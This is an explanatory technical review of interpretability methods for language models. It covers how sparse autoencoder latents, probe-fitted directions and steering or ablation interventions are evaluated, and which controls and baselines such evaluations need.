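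Templeton and colleagues tested whether the SAE had just rediscovered neurons. Of the latents they sampled, 82 percent had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer. They then had another model, Claude 3 Opus, describe 100 random latents and 100 random neurons and predict their activations. Its predictions were significantly more accurate for the latents on average. This shows that the latents are easier to describe than neurons, but not that they are easier to describe than random directions, which the comparison did not include.

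Some individual latents passed harder tests. One that was active on a misspelled variable name in Python also responded to similar bugs in C and Scheme, to division by zero and to invalid function arguments, but not to spelling mistakes in English prose. "Errors in code" therefore fits its behaviour better than a simpler description such as "typos". The researchers chose such examples because they were striking, so we cannot infer from them how many latents are this specific.

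### Recovering features that are known in advance

Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so researchers test SAEs on synthetic activation vectors built from known features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the features and made each vector by adding up about 20 of them with varying strengths. They trained four SAE designs on the vectors, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones to match the data. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent's decoder direction had a cosine above 0.8 with it (the cosine is the inner product of two directions, 1 if they are identical and 0 if perpendicular).

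When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (a design with nested groups of latents) explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features (3 of 3,200 for BatchTopK).

When some features were much more common than others, as seems likely in real networks, all four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features, and the other three recovered between 7 and 9 percent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common ones.

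Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the right directions. However, the second result is better than the count of recovered features suggests, because the count gives common and rare features equal weight. The most common features occurred on about 6 percent of inputs and the rarest on about one in 300,000. An SAE that recovered exactly the most common 8 percent of features would cover roughly 55 percent of all feature occurrences, and one that recovered exactly the most common 43 percent would cover almost 99 percent.

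The synthetic data are also very crowded. With 20 active features in 100 dimensions, a reading along a true feature direction contains noise of about √20 × 0.1 ≈ 0.45, for a feature whose typical strength is 1. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, 160 active features in random directions would give noise of about 0.26. But crowding cannot be the whole explanation, because TopK recovered nearly every feature from equally crowded data when all features were equally common.

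Korznikov and colleagues list their assumption that features occur independently as a limitation. The more realistic *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates large synthetic datasets in which features are correlated and form hierarchies. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call it a lower bound, because an SAE design that fails when activations really are sums of feature directions is unlikely to work on a language model. Korznikov and colleagues also tested their four designs on this benchmark. With 20 active latents, the average cosine between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the other three, even though all four explained at least 77 percent of the variance.

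### SAEs with frozen random parts

To test SAEs on real activations, Korznikov and colleagues asked how well an SAE does if part of it stays random. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and compared them with three restricted versions:

- The frozen decoder writes along random directions that never change, while the encoder trains normally.
- The soft-frozen decoder can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start. The encoder again trains normally.
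- The frozen encoder reads along random directions that never change, while the thresholds and the decoder train normally.

The evaluation used four measures, the first of which was the share of variance explained. For the description score, GPT-4o-mini described a latent from up to 15 of its top texts, then used the description to predict which of 100 other texts activated it. The probing test picked the one latent that best separated labelled examples, such as positive and negative reviews, and measured how accurately a classifier could predict the label from that latent. The editing test swapped latent values between, for example, "Paris" and "Tokyo" to check whether the model would place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language.

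The table gives the results for the BatchTopK design with about 160 active latents per token. Random guessing would score 0.5 on the description and probing tests.

| Version | Variance explained | Description | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | – | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | about 30% of latents above 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

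Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs on these tests, so a good score does not prove that an SAE has found meaningful features. They stress that they are criticizing the tests, not SAEs as such.

The conclusion about the tests is sound, but "match" overstates how well the baselines do. No single baseline does as well as the trained SAE in every column. The frozen decoder comes closest on probing, and the soft-frozen decoder comes closest on the rest. Across two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than the baselines in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Each version had three training runs, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that two versions perform equally well.

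Another problem is that an edit that does nothing should get an editing score of about 0.5, because the score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same. On Llama-3-8B, the trained SAE scored 0.527, and one frozen-decoder version scored 0.485 even though it explained none of the variance and did no better than guessing on probing. The test can therefore hardly separate a good SAE from a useless one on that model. The Gemma layer in the table is more informative, because the trained SAE scores well above 0.5 there, and only the soft-frozen version scores about as well.

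In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), Chanin tested SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests, from which Korznikov and colleagues took their probing task. Two of its measures failed several checks at their usual settings, and the others were noisy. Some of the checks used synthetic data and SAEs ranging from ones with random weights to a perfect one built from the true features. A measure that cannot rank these extremes correctly is of little use for comparing the SAEs in between.

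### How random is a soft-frozen direction?

In the soft-frozen result, directions close to random ones get nearly the same description scores as trained ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems that any direction can be read as a feature. Shi and colleagues describe the soft-frozen directions as barely moving from their random initialization, but in a space with thousands of dimensions, a direction can change substantially and still have a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point.

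Any direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start r has the form

d = 0.8 r + 0.6 u,

where u is a direction at a right angle to r that training can choose freely. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically overlaps a given feature by 1/√2304, or about 0.02. If training sets u to point along the feature, the overlap rises to about 0.6, or 29 times the chance value. Several latents can also work together. If four of them learn the same feature from different random starts and are equally active, their random parts mostly cancel, and their sum has a cosine of about 0.83 with the feature.

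Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any of the 73,728 soft-frozen directions can reach a cosine of 0.8 with a given feature is below one in 10³¹⁵. The calculation is correct, but it rules out only close alignment. They also tried stricter limits. When they required a cosine of 0.95, the variance explained fell to 0.69, while the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. Even this limit allows a learned part of up to 0.31, 15 times the chance overlap.

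The high description scores of the frozen-decoder and soft-frozen versions don't show whether random directions are readable. A latent's description depends on which texts activate it, and the encoder determines that. In both versions the encoder was free to learn any direction, and only the decoder directions were random or partly random.

The three versions show that an SAE can rebuild activations and pass common tests without accurate decoder directions. This matters because researchers often treat the decoder direction as the feature itself.

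### Reading fixed random projections

The frozen encoder is the version that tests random directions, because each of its latents depends on a fixed random projection. About 30 percent of the latents tested had description scores above 0.7, whereas the trained SAE averaged 0.90. A score of 0.7 means that GPT-4o-mini classified 70 of the 100 texts correctly, which would almost never happen by guessing. Some random directions therefore have descriptions that hold for new texts as well as for the top ten, but most scored 0.7 or lower.

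Annotators found a pattern for a much higher share of random directions in BERT, 82 percent, but their task was easier because nobody had to predict anything from the pattern.

The frozen encoder also uses only the largest projections. With 160 of 73,728 latents active per token, an average latent is active on about one token in 460. The test includes texts that activate the latent weakly, but even those lie in the top fraction of a percent of its projections. As with top inputs, the tokens above the threshold may come from one or two clusters, and a description of those clusters would then predict the latent fairly well. So the result extends what people saw in top inputs to a slightly larger set of inputs, but it does not show that the projection tracks one property over its whole range.

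### SAEs trained on untrained transformers

If clusters in the data can make random directions describable, SAEs should find describable latents even in a network that has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* tests this by training SAEs on ordinary Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights, then scoring 100 latents from each SAE with the fuzzing test.

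In many settings, trained and random models had similar scores, particularly when the models were larger. As a further control, the researchers gave a trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so that no token had a consistent representation. Scores then dropped almost to chance. High scores therefore require some consistent structure in the input but not a trained network.

One explanation is that the random network passes on structure already in the text. Suppose the input vectors are sums of sparse features, x = Dz, where the columns of D are feature directions and z holds their strengths. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which has the same sparse strengths along new directions. An SAE could recover these features even though the network has computed nothing useful. In toy experiments, random networks with a nonlinearity also seemed to make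 their inputs sparser. The researchers leave open which effect matters more.

The latents from random and trained models differed in kind. The researchers measured how many different tokens each latent's strongest activations were spread over. In trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In random models it stayed low, so most latents responded to one token or a few. A latent for a single word gets full marks on the fuzzing test because it is easy to describe, and a latent for sarcasm gets no extra credit for being more abstract.

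SAE researchers seem to accept the result but not the most pessimistic reading of it. According to a commenter on the forum question *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and others replied that the findings are valid but partly due to the scoring pipeline. The researchers who ran the experiment object to inferring learned features from a high average score, but they also deny that SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

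### Different seeds, different directions

If an SAE finds the network's own features, training it again with a different random seed should produce the same directions. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK SAEs on identical data in the same order, changing only the seed. They paired the latents of the two SAEs to make the overall match as close as possible, and counted a latent as shared if both its encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its partner.

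SAEs trained with different seeds shared 42 percent of their latents on Pythia-160M, with about 32,000 latents each, and 30 percent on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 each. Adding more seeds only slowly increased the share of latents found in at least one other SAE. With nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35 percent of one SAE's latents still appeared in none of the others. Overlap decreased with SAE size and increased with longer training. The older ReLU design with an activity penalty was more consistent across seeds than TopK, even though TopK did best on synthetic data.

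Many of the unshared latents were easy to describe, though shared latents scored higher on average. One unshared latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and had a detection score of 0.87. Its partner in the other SAE had a cosine of only 0.10 with it and a vague description about characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activation space, not a complete list of the features that a model "truly" uses.

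However, the agreement is far greater than chance. In the 768 dimensions of the Pythia layer, even the closest of 32,000 random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.15 with a given latent, so unrelated SAEs would share no latents. If two latents each keep a cosine of 0.8 with their independent random starts, they can agree only through their learned parts, which have length 0.6. This limits the cosine between them to about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. To agree at 0.7, each needs a learned part of length about 0.84, so the shared latents in these SAEs have moved much further than the soft-frozen rule allows.

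Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied how latents that reappear across SAEs differ from those that don't. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2, and for each latent they counted how many of the other SAEs contained a similar decoder direction. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 percent of them, though these SAEs were smaller than those of Paulo and Belrose, and the encoder directions did not have to match. Most latents reappeared either in nearly every SAE or in almost none.

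Removing the stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. That ratio roughly compensates for how rarely the unstable latents are active. The unstable latents mostly responded to surface details such as fragments of words. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of their descriptions, compared with 11 percent for stable latents. Given only a latent's description, GPT-5 could identify its group with 88 percent accuracy.

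The unstable directions differed from run to run but lay in much the same region of the space each time. Gerasimov and colleagues infer that different SAEs often use different axes for the same region, just as different pairs of non-parallel lines can serve as axes for the same flat sheet of paper. They reproduced the effect in synthetic data, where SAEs found the subspace that held a group of features but not the individual features. The region is fairly large, with an effective dimension about 60 percent of the layer's, compared with 80 percent for the stable latents.

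After brief further training, an SAE built from the most stable latents of several runs explained about as much variance as an ordinary SAE. The direction of an unstable latent may depend more on the SAE's random seed than on the network.

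## Directions fitted to labelled examples

A researcher who already has a property in mind can look for a direction without using a sparse autoencoder. They collect examples with and without the property, run them through the network, and fit a direction that separates the two groups. The fit often succeeds even when the labels are meaningless, so we can learn little about the network from a successful fit alone.

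### Three ways to fit a direction

The simplest method takes the difference between two averages. Let μ₁ be the mean activation vector of the examples with the property and μ₀ the mean of those without it. The direction is

v = (μ₁ − μ₀) / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖,

and an input counts as having the property if its projection onto v lies beyond the midpoint between the two projected means.

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on activation vectors to predict the label. In a common form, logistic regression, it estimates

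P(property | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−⟨w, h⟩ − b)).

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to make the correct labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty that keeps w short. The fitted direction is w divided by its length.

These two methods can give different directions without either being wrong. Suppose a network stores French along (1, 0) and dogs along (0.6, 0.8), and each property occurs in half of the texts, independently of the other. Dogs are equally common in French and other texts, so the difference of means for French is (1, 0), the direction in which French moves the activation vector. But the dog property also adds 0.6 to a text's projection onto (1, 0). A lightly penalized probe avoids this interference by using (0.8, −0.6), which is at a right angle to the dog direction and has a cosine of 0.8 with the difference of means. The difference of means describes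 how the network writes the property, like a decoder direction in a sparse autoencoder, and the probe describes how to read it, like an encoder direction.

The difference of means also includes any other average difference between the groups. If 60 percent of the French examples mention a dog and 10 percent of the others do, the difference of means includes the dog direction multiplied by 0.5.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a third variant for image classifiers, the concept activation vector. The user collects pictures of a concept, such as stripes, and a linear classifier learns to separate their activations from those of random pictures. The concept activation vector v is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. So far this is an ordinary probe, but Kim and colleagues then check whether the rest of the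 network responds to it. With g_k as the function from this layer to the network's score for class k, they compute

S(x) = ⟨∇g_k(φ(x)), v⟩,

which is positive if a small step along v would raise the score. The share of zebra pictures with a positive S is the TCAV score of stripes for zebras (TCAV stands for testing with concept activation vectors).

Kim and colleagues warn that even a random set of pictures produces a vector. They therefore repeat the fit, typically 500 times, each time contrasting the concept pictures with a new random set. They keep a result only if the average TCAV score differs significantly from 0.5. In one layer, this test removed a misleading high score for the concept "dotted" in zebra pictures.

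A set of random pictures can pass the test as a "concept", because the concept pictures stay the same in every run. Suppose the concept is 30 random pictures, contrasted each time with 30 others. The differences of means from any two runs then have a cosine of about 0.5, since they share half of their data. Their TCAV scores can deviate from 0.5 in the same direction every time, and with 500 runs even a small deviation is significant. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021), a study of attacks on such methods, uses a better control by comparing the scores for the concept pictures with the scores for random pictures.

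### Why a perfect fit proves little

In a space with many dimensions, a plane can separate almost any small set of points, however someone labels them. Thomas Cover published the exact count in 1965. Take p points in n dimensions in general position, which means that any n or fewer of them are linearly independent. There are 2^p ways to divide them into two classes, and a plane through the origin can separate

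C(p, n) = 2 × [ (p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose n−1) ]

of them. (Cover and Efron trace the underlying geometric theorem to Steiner, who proved it for two and three dimensions in 1826.)

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding one point at a time. Take a separable labelling of the first p points. If one of its separating planes passes through the new point, a slight shift puts that point on either side, which gives two labellings. Otherwise the new point can have only one label. Forcing the plane through a fixed point uses up one dimension, so the first case occurs C(p, n−1) times, and

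C(p+1, n) = C(p, n) + C(p, n−1).

When p = 2n, the sum in the formula contains the first half of the binomial coefficients for 2n − 1. By symmetry, they add up to half of 2^(2n−1), so C(2n, n) is half of the 2^(2n) possible labellings. In the 768 dimensions of a small language model, half of all labellings of 1,536 points therefore have a plane through the origin that separates the two classes.

The share of labellings that are separable drops abruptly around this number. Every labelling of 768 or fewer points is separable, and so is nearly every labelling of 1,000 points, but fewer than one in 10²⁴ labellings of 2,000 points is. Concept activation vectors are fitted to far fewer examples than there are dimensions. Kim and colleagues sometimes used only 30 pictures of a concept, and they flatten a whole layer's activations into one vector. A layer with 512 channels on a 14-by-14 grid gives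 100,352 numbers, so a classifier could separate 30 pictures from any others by accident.

Larger datasets reduce the problem only gradually. A least-squares probe fitted to 3,000 randomly labelled examples in 768 dimensions still classifies about 72 percent of them correctly. Real activation vectors may also lie close to a lower-dimensional subspace, in which case fewer labellings are separable than the formula gives.

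### Held-out data and control tasks

The first safeguard is to measure accuracy on examples the probe did not see in training. A probe that has only memorized random labels then drops to 50 percent. This test is only a minimum requirement, because new examples from the same collection often contain the same words in the same roles.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much accuracy a probe can gain from recognizing words. They trained probes on activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model, to assign each word in a sentence one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it in every sentence, so "dog" might always be tagged as an adverb. These tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can predict them on new sentences only by identifying the word and remembering its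 tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The neural probe's extra tenth of a point on the real tags may come from its greater ability to memorize. Even the linear probe learned 71 percent of the meaningless tags. The control also affects comparisons between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may be more accurate on the first layer only because words are easier to identify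 there.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is a poor match for the real one. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible probe simply memorizes each word's tag. Selectivity therefore compares tasks that differ in more than their labels. The objection is fair, and it makes the size of a selectivity score hard to interpret, but it doesn't justify trusting a probe that does as well on random tags as on real ones.

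High selectivity also doesn't prove that a probe detects the target property, because a control task rules out only the explanation it was designed to rule out. If every French text in the data is also about cooking, a probe for French can be highly selective while detecting cooking instead. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore reads too much into high selectivity when it says that it indicates that the representation encodes the target property.

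Recent work designs controls to test for a suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other link between states and labels. In the main layers, all 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

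An untrained network is another control, because a probe given enough examples can use it to memorise which words are nouns. Zhang and Bowman (2018), cited by Hewitt and Liang, found that giving the probe less training data helps to tell trained representations from random ones, probably because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a long list of words.

None of these controls tests whether the direction works on different data. Early results on word analogies suggest it may not. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, reportedly scored 75 percent on one analogy test but less than 30 percent on a larger one with more kinds of relation.

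### The board state in Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT is a small transformer trained to continue games of Othello. Its input is a list of moves and doesn't include the board. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues used linear probes to test whether the contents of each square could be read from the model's residual stream.

Probes trained with the labels "black" and "white" were only 62 to 75 percent accurate, according to the summary by Lee and colleagues. With the labels "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player whose turn it is, the same type of probe reached 99 percent accuracy in a middle layer of the same network, on the same games.

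Simple algebra shows why relabelling can matter so much. For an occupied board square, let m be 1 if the piece belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let s be 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. The product m × s is then 1 if the piece is black and −1 if it is white. If the network stores m and s along two separate directions, the four combinations form the corners of a square, with the two black cases at opposite corners. A straight line can put at most three of the four on the correct side, so a linear probe for color fails, even though color is the product of two values that linear probes can read.

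A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks some information, because the researcher may have chosen labels that don't match the categories the network uses. "Mine and yours" is the more useful division for predicting legal moves because the rules are the same for both players, so one computation can serve both.

The example also shows how a researcher can misread a direction. A probe trained only on Black's turns would do equally well with either pair of labels, because "black" and "mine" refer to the same pieces on those turns. It would also do well on held-out positions from Black's turns. But if the researcher named the direction "black" and then tested the probe on White's turns, nearly every answer would be reversed.

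### True and false statements

The same ambiguity affects the search for a direction that separates true statements from false ones. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) fitted directions to one set of simple statements that were clearly true or false, such as which country a city is in, and tested those directions on other sets. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, credits them with finding a truth direction that consistently identifies true statements across topics.

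"Consistently" is too generous, because probes fitted to affirmative statements often fail on negated ones. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain this with two directions instead of one. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. In a simplified form of their account, the part of the activation vector that depends on truth is

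t g + t p q,

where g and q are vectors at a right angle to each other. The product t p has a plain meaning. It is 1 for "Paris is in France", which is true and affirmative, and also for "Paris is not in France", which is false and negated. So q can be read as recording whether the city and the country belong together, whatever the sentence claims about them.

Among affirmative statements, p is always 1, and truth and a matching pair are the same thing. The difference of means is then 2(g + q), a mixture of both. A negated statement contributes t(g − q), and its inner product with g + q is

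t(‖g‖² − ‖q‖²).

If g and q are equally long, the reading for negated statements is zero and the probe can only guess. If q is longer, the probe classifies true negated statements as false and false ones as true. If the training data contains equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, q cancels out of the difference of means, leaving 2g, which works for both kinds.

Held-out affirmative statements could not have revealed the problem, however many were tested. Bürger and colleagues found the two-dimensional pattern in several models, including LLaMA3-8B and Gemma-7B, and a classifier built on it reached 94 percent accuracy. The evidence suggests that a direction can track the truth of simple factual statements across some changes of topic and grammar, provided the training data vary in the right ways.

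Lee and colleagues report that in a 2025 study of six properties, including truthfulness, sycophancy and refusal, linear probes worked best at the 15th of 28 layers in one model. They also describe work by Merullo and colleagues (2025) on relations between things, such as a country and its capital. A linear map from the first to the second tended to exist when the pair often appeared together in the training data, but not for rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives. Whether a property has a linear form can therefore depend on how often it appears in the training data.

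A direction can change its meaning within one conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen and colleagues (2026) measured statements along directions fitted to separate factual from non-factual answers. Some statements changed from factual to non-factual on this measure by the end of a conversation, and others changed the opposite way. The changes mostly affected statements related to the conversation, while general facts kept their classification. One interpretation is that the direction represents what counts as true in the current context, such as a role-play. In the short, isolated examples used for fitting, that is the same as what is actually true.

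### The linear representation hypothesis

Most of this work assumes some version of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent properties as directions. Lee and colleagues counted 2 new papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. They distinguish a strong version, that all features are directions, from a weak one, that some are. Days of the week arranged in a circle are a counterexample to the strong version. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because its defenders can say that any counterexample is not one of the features it covers.

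Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, gave the idea a precise form. They separate three claims about a concept such as male versus female:

- Subspace: the steps from "king" to "queen", from "man" to "woman" and so on all point the same way.
- Measurement: a linear probe can read the concept.
- Intervention: adding a vector changes the concept and leaves unrelated ones alone.

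Their analysis concerns the end of the network, where a language model compares a context vector λ(x) with an output vector γ(y) for each word y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(⟨λ(x), γ(y)⟩). For the choice between two words, this gives

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = ⟨λ(x), γ(queen) − γ(king)⟩.

If all such differences are positive multiples of one vector γ̄, projecting λ(x) onto γ̄ predicts the choice for every pair, so the first claim implies the second. If French texts were mostly about men, an ordinary probe for French might also learn to detect gender. The vector γ̄ avoids this problem because it comes from word pairs that differ only in language.

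Here too, writing a property requires a different vector from reading it. For the intervention to change only gender, its vector, λ̄, must have a positive inner product with the γ̄ for gender and an inner product of zero with the γ̄ of every concept that can vary independently of gender, such as language.

Whether the two vectors represent "the same direction", or whether two concepts are perpendicular, depends on the choice of inner product, which training does not determine. Replacing every γ(y) with Aγ(y) and every λ(x) with A⁻ᵀλ(x), where A is any invertible matrix and A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of its inverse, leaves all the inner products ⟨λ(x), γ(y)⟩ unchanged, so the model makes identical predictions. But it can change the angles between concepts. For example, if A sends (1, 0) to itself and (0, 1) to (1, 1), two concepts that lay along those perpendicular vectors end up 45 degrees apart.

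Park and colleagues propose to fix the choice by requiring concepts that can vary independently to be perpendicular. They call this a causal inner product. With the added assumption that such concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, and one simplifying choice that they admit they can't justify from principle, they arrive at

⟨γ, γ′⟩_C = γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ′,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the output vectors of all words. Under this inner product, the reading and writing vectors for a concept coincide.

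They tested the idea on LLaMA-2 7B with 27 concepts, each defined by 4 to 63 word pairs. For each pair, they computed the concept's direction from the other pairs and measured how well the left-out pair aligned with it. Pairs for nearly all the concepts aligned much better than 100,000 random word pairs. The clear exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as a bus and its seats. The French-to-Spanish direction, although computed from single words, also separated Wikipedia texts in the two languages, while the male–female direction did not.

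The evidence for the inner product itself is weaker. Most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular, as predicted, but *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that this happens practically everywhere, including where it should not. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine of two random directions is typically about 0.016, so the concepts' meanings aren't needed to explain why their directions are nearly perpendicular. Concepts of the same type, such as the verb forms, did overlap noticeably, but some of that overlap comes from shared words. The steps from "add" to "adding" and from "adding" to "adds" both involve "adding", so they would have a cosine of about −0.5 even if the word vectors were random.

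A better argument for taking the choice of inner product seriously is that it affects conclusions in practice. The ordinary inner product gave similar results to the causal one in LLaMA-2, with some exceptions, but failed to capture meaning in Gemma-2B. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, extend the point to other parts of a transformer. The coordinates of an attention head's queries and keys can be changed together without changing the function the head computes, so the angle between two query directions can differ between sets of weights that compute the same function. They also point out that a difference of means and a probe transform differently under a change of coordinates, so the cosine between them has no fixed meaning until someone specifies the inner product.

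Park and colleagues' theory covers only the last layer, whereas experiments usually find the clearest linear readings in the middle of a network. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem. They propose that researchers who claim a linear representation should name the model, layer, feature and data, and state how much error the claim allows. Researchers should also state whether the network uses the feature or whether the feature can merely be read from the layer. A probe can establish only that the feature can be read, which is why Shi and colleagues place a successful probe near the bottom of their scale of evidence.

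## Changing a direction and watching the output

Researchers test whether later layers use a direction by changing the activation vector along it while the network runs and comparing the output with that of an unchanged run. Shi and colleagues require this kind of intervention for any claim near the top of their scale of evidence.

### Steering, ablation and patching

Steering adds a fixed multiple of a direction v to the activation vector h:

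h → h + αv

Ablation removes the part of h that lies along v:

h → h − ⟨h, v⟩v

Patching replaces the projection of h with the projection of h′, the activation vector for another input:

h → h + (⟨h′, v⟩ − ⟨h, v⟩)v

In the two-neuron network that stores French along v = (0.6, 0.8) and dogs along (0.8, −0.6), an English text about a dog gives (4, −3). Steering this vector with α = 5 gives (7, 1), the vector for a French text about a dog. Ablating v from (7, 1) gives (4, −3) again. Patching in the projection from a text with French at strength 2 changes (7, 1) to (5.2, −1.4), which has French at strength 2 and dogs still at strength 5.

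Each intervention supports a different claim. If steering has the expected effect, pushing along v is enough to produce the behavior. This doesn't show that the network normally uses v, because a large α can push h to a value that no input produces. If ablation destroys a behavior, the behavior depends on something along v. If ablation has no effect, v may be irrelevant, the network may hold a second copy of the information, or later layers may compensate. Patching comes closest to testing whether v carries the value of a property, since h and h′ can come from two inputs that differ only in that property.

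All three need a control, because any large enough change to the activation vector affects the output. The obvious control is an equally large change along a random direction. For steering, this means using the same α. Ablation is harder to match. In the 768-dimensional layer with 20 active features, a feature at strength 1 has a projection of about 1, while a random direction has a typical projection of 0.16. Ablating the random direction therefore moves the activation vector only about a sixth as far, and would usually have less effect even if later layers were equally sensitive to both. Subtracting the same length along the random direction is a fairer control.

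### Sensitive directions in GPT-2

Random directions also come in different kinds. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, and an experiment on GPT-2 shows how much this can matter.

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024) reasoned that a network in superposition has to suppress small amounts of interference. Small changes to an activation vector should then have little effect, and a change concentrated on a few features should overcome the suppression at a smaller size than one spread over many. They changed the residual stream near the start of the smallest GPT-2 and measured how much the predicted next-token probabilities changed. They found a plateau around real activation vectors, where the predictions barely changed until the vector had turned by about 40 degrees. Vectors drawn from a Gaussian distribution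 had no such plateau.

A follow-up experiment compared moving real activation vectors towards other real ones with moving them towards random vectors that had the same mean and covariance as real activations. The model's predictions changed sooner when the vectors moved towards real activations, as expected if the difference between two real activations consists of a limited number of features.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in this comparison. Moving from a starting vector b toward a target t means moving along t − b, which also subtracts part of b. If b and t are equally long and perpendicular (once the average activation is removed), t − b has a cosine of −0.71 with b. They replaced t − b with the difference between two other vectors and repeated the experiment in a middle layer on about 2 million tokens. Differences between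 real activations now had almost the same effect as differences between random vectors with matched covariance. Both had more effect than isotropic random directions, which are equally likely to point anywhere. Heimersheim has since added a note to the original post saying that he is less confident in its result on sensitive directions.

The comparison for SAE directions also depends on the control. Lee and Heimersheim moved activations along the decoder directions of latents that were inactive in the text. For every SAE they tested, these directions changed the model's predictions more, on average, than isotropic directions did. Compared with covariance-matched directions, the directions from some SAEs had larger effects and those from others had smaller ones. Effects were stronger for SAEs with fewer active latents. Much of the advantage over isotropic directions may therefore arise because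 SAE directions lie where activations vary most. SAEs trained to preserve the model's predictions did not find more influential directions than ordinary SAEs did.

Covariance matching is a demanding control, because directions in which activations vary a lot probably contain many features. SAE directions that only tie with it may still be meaningful, but the size of their effect is weak evidence that they are the network's own units. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) adds to the doubt by showing that vectors built from SAE latents lacked the plateaus around real activations, even when their statistics and geometry were realistic. A list of active latents therefore leaves out something about real activations.

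### A measure taken on the weights

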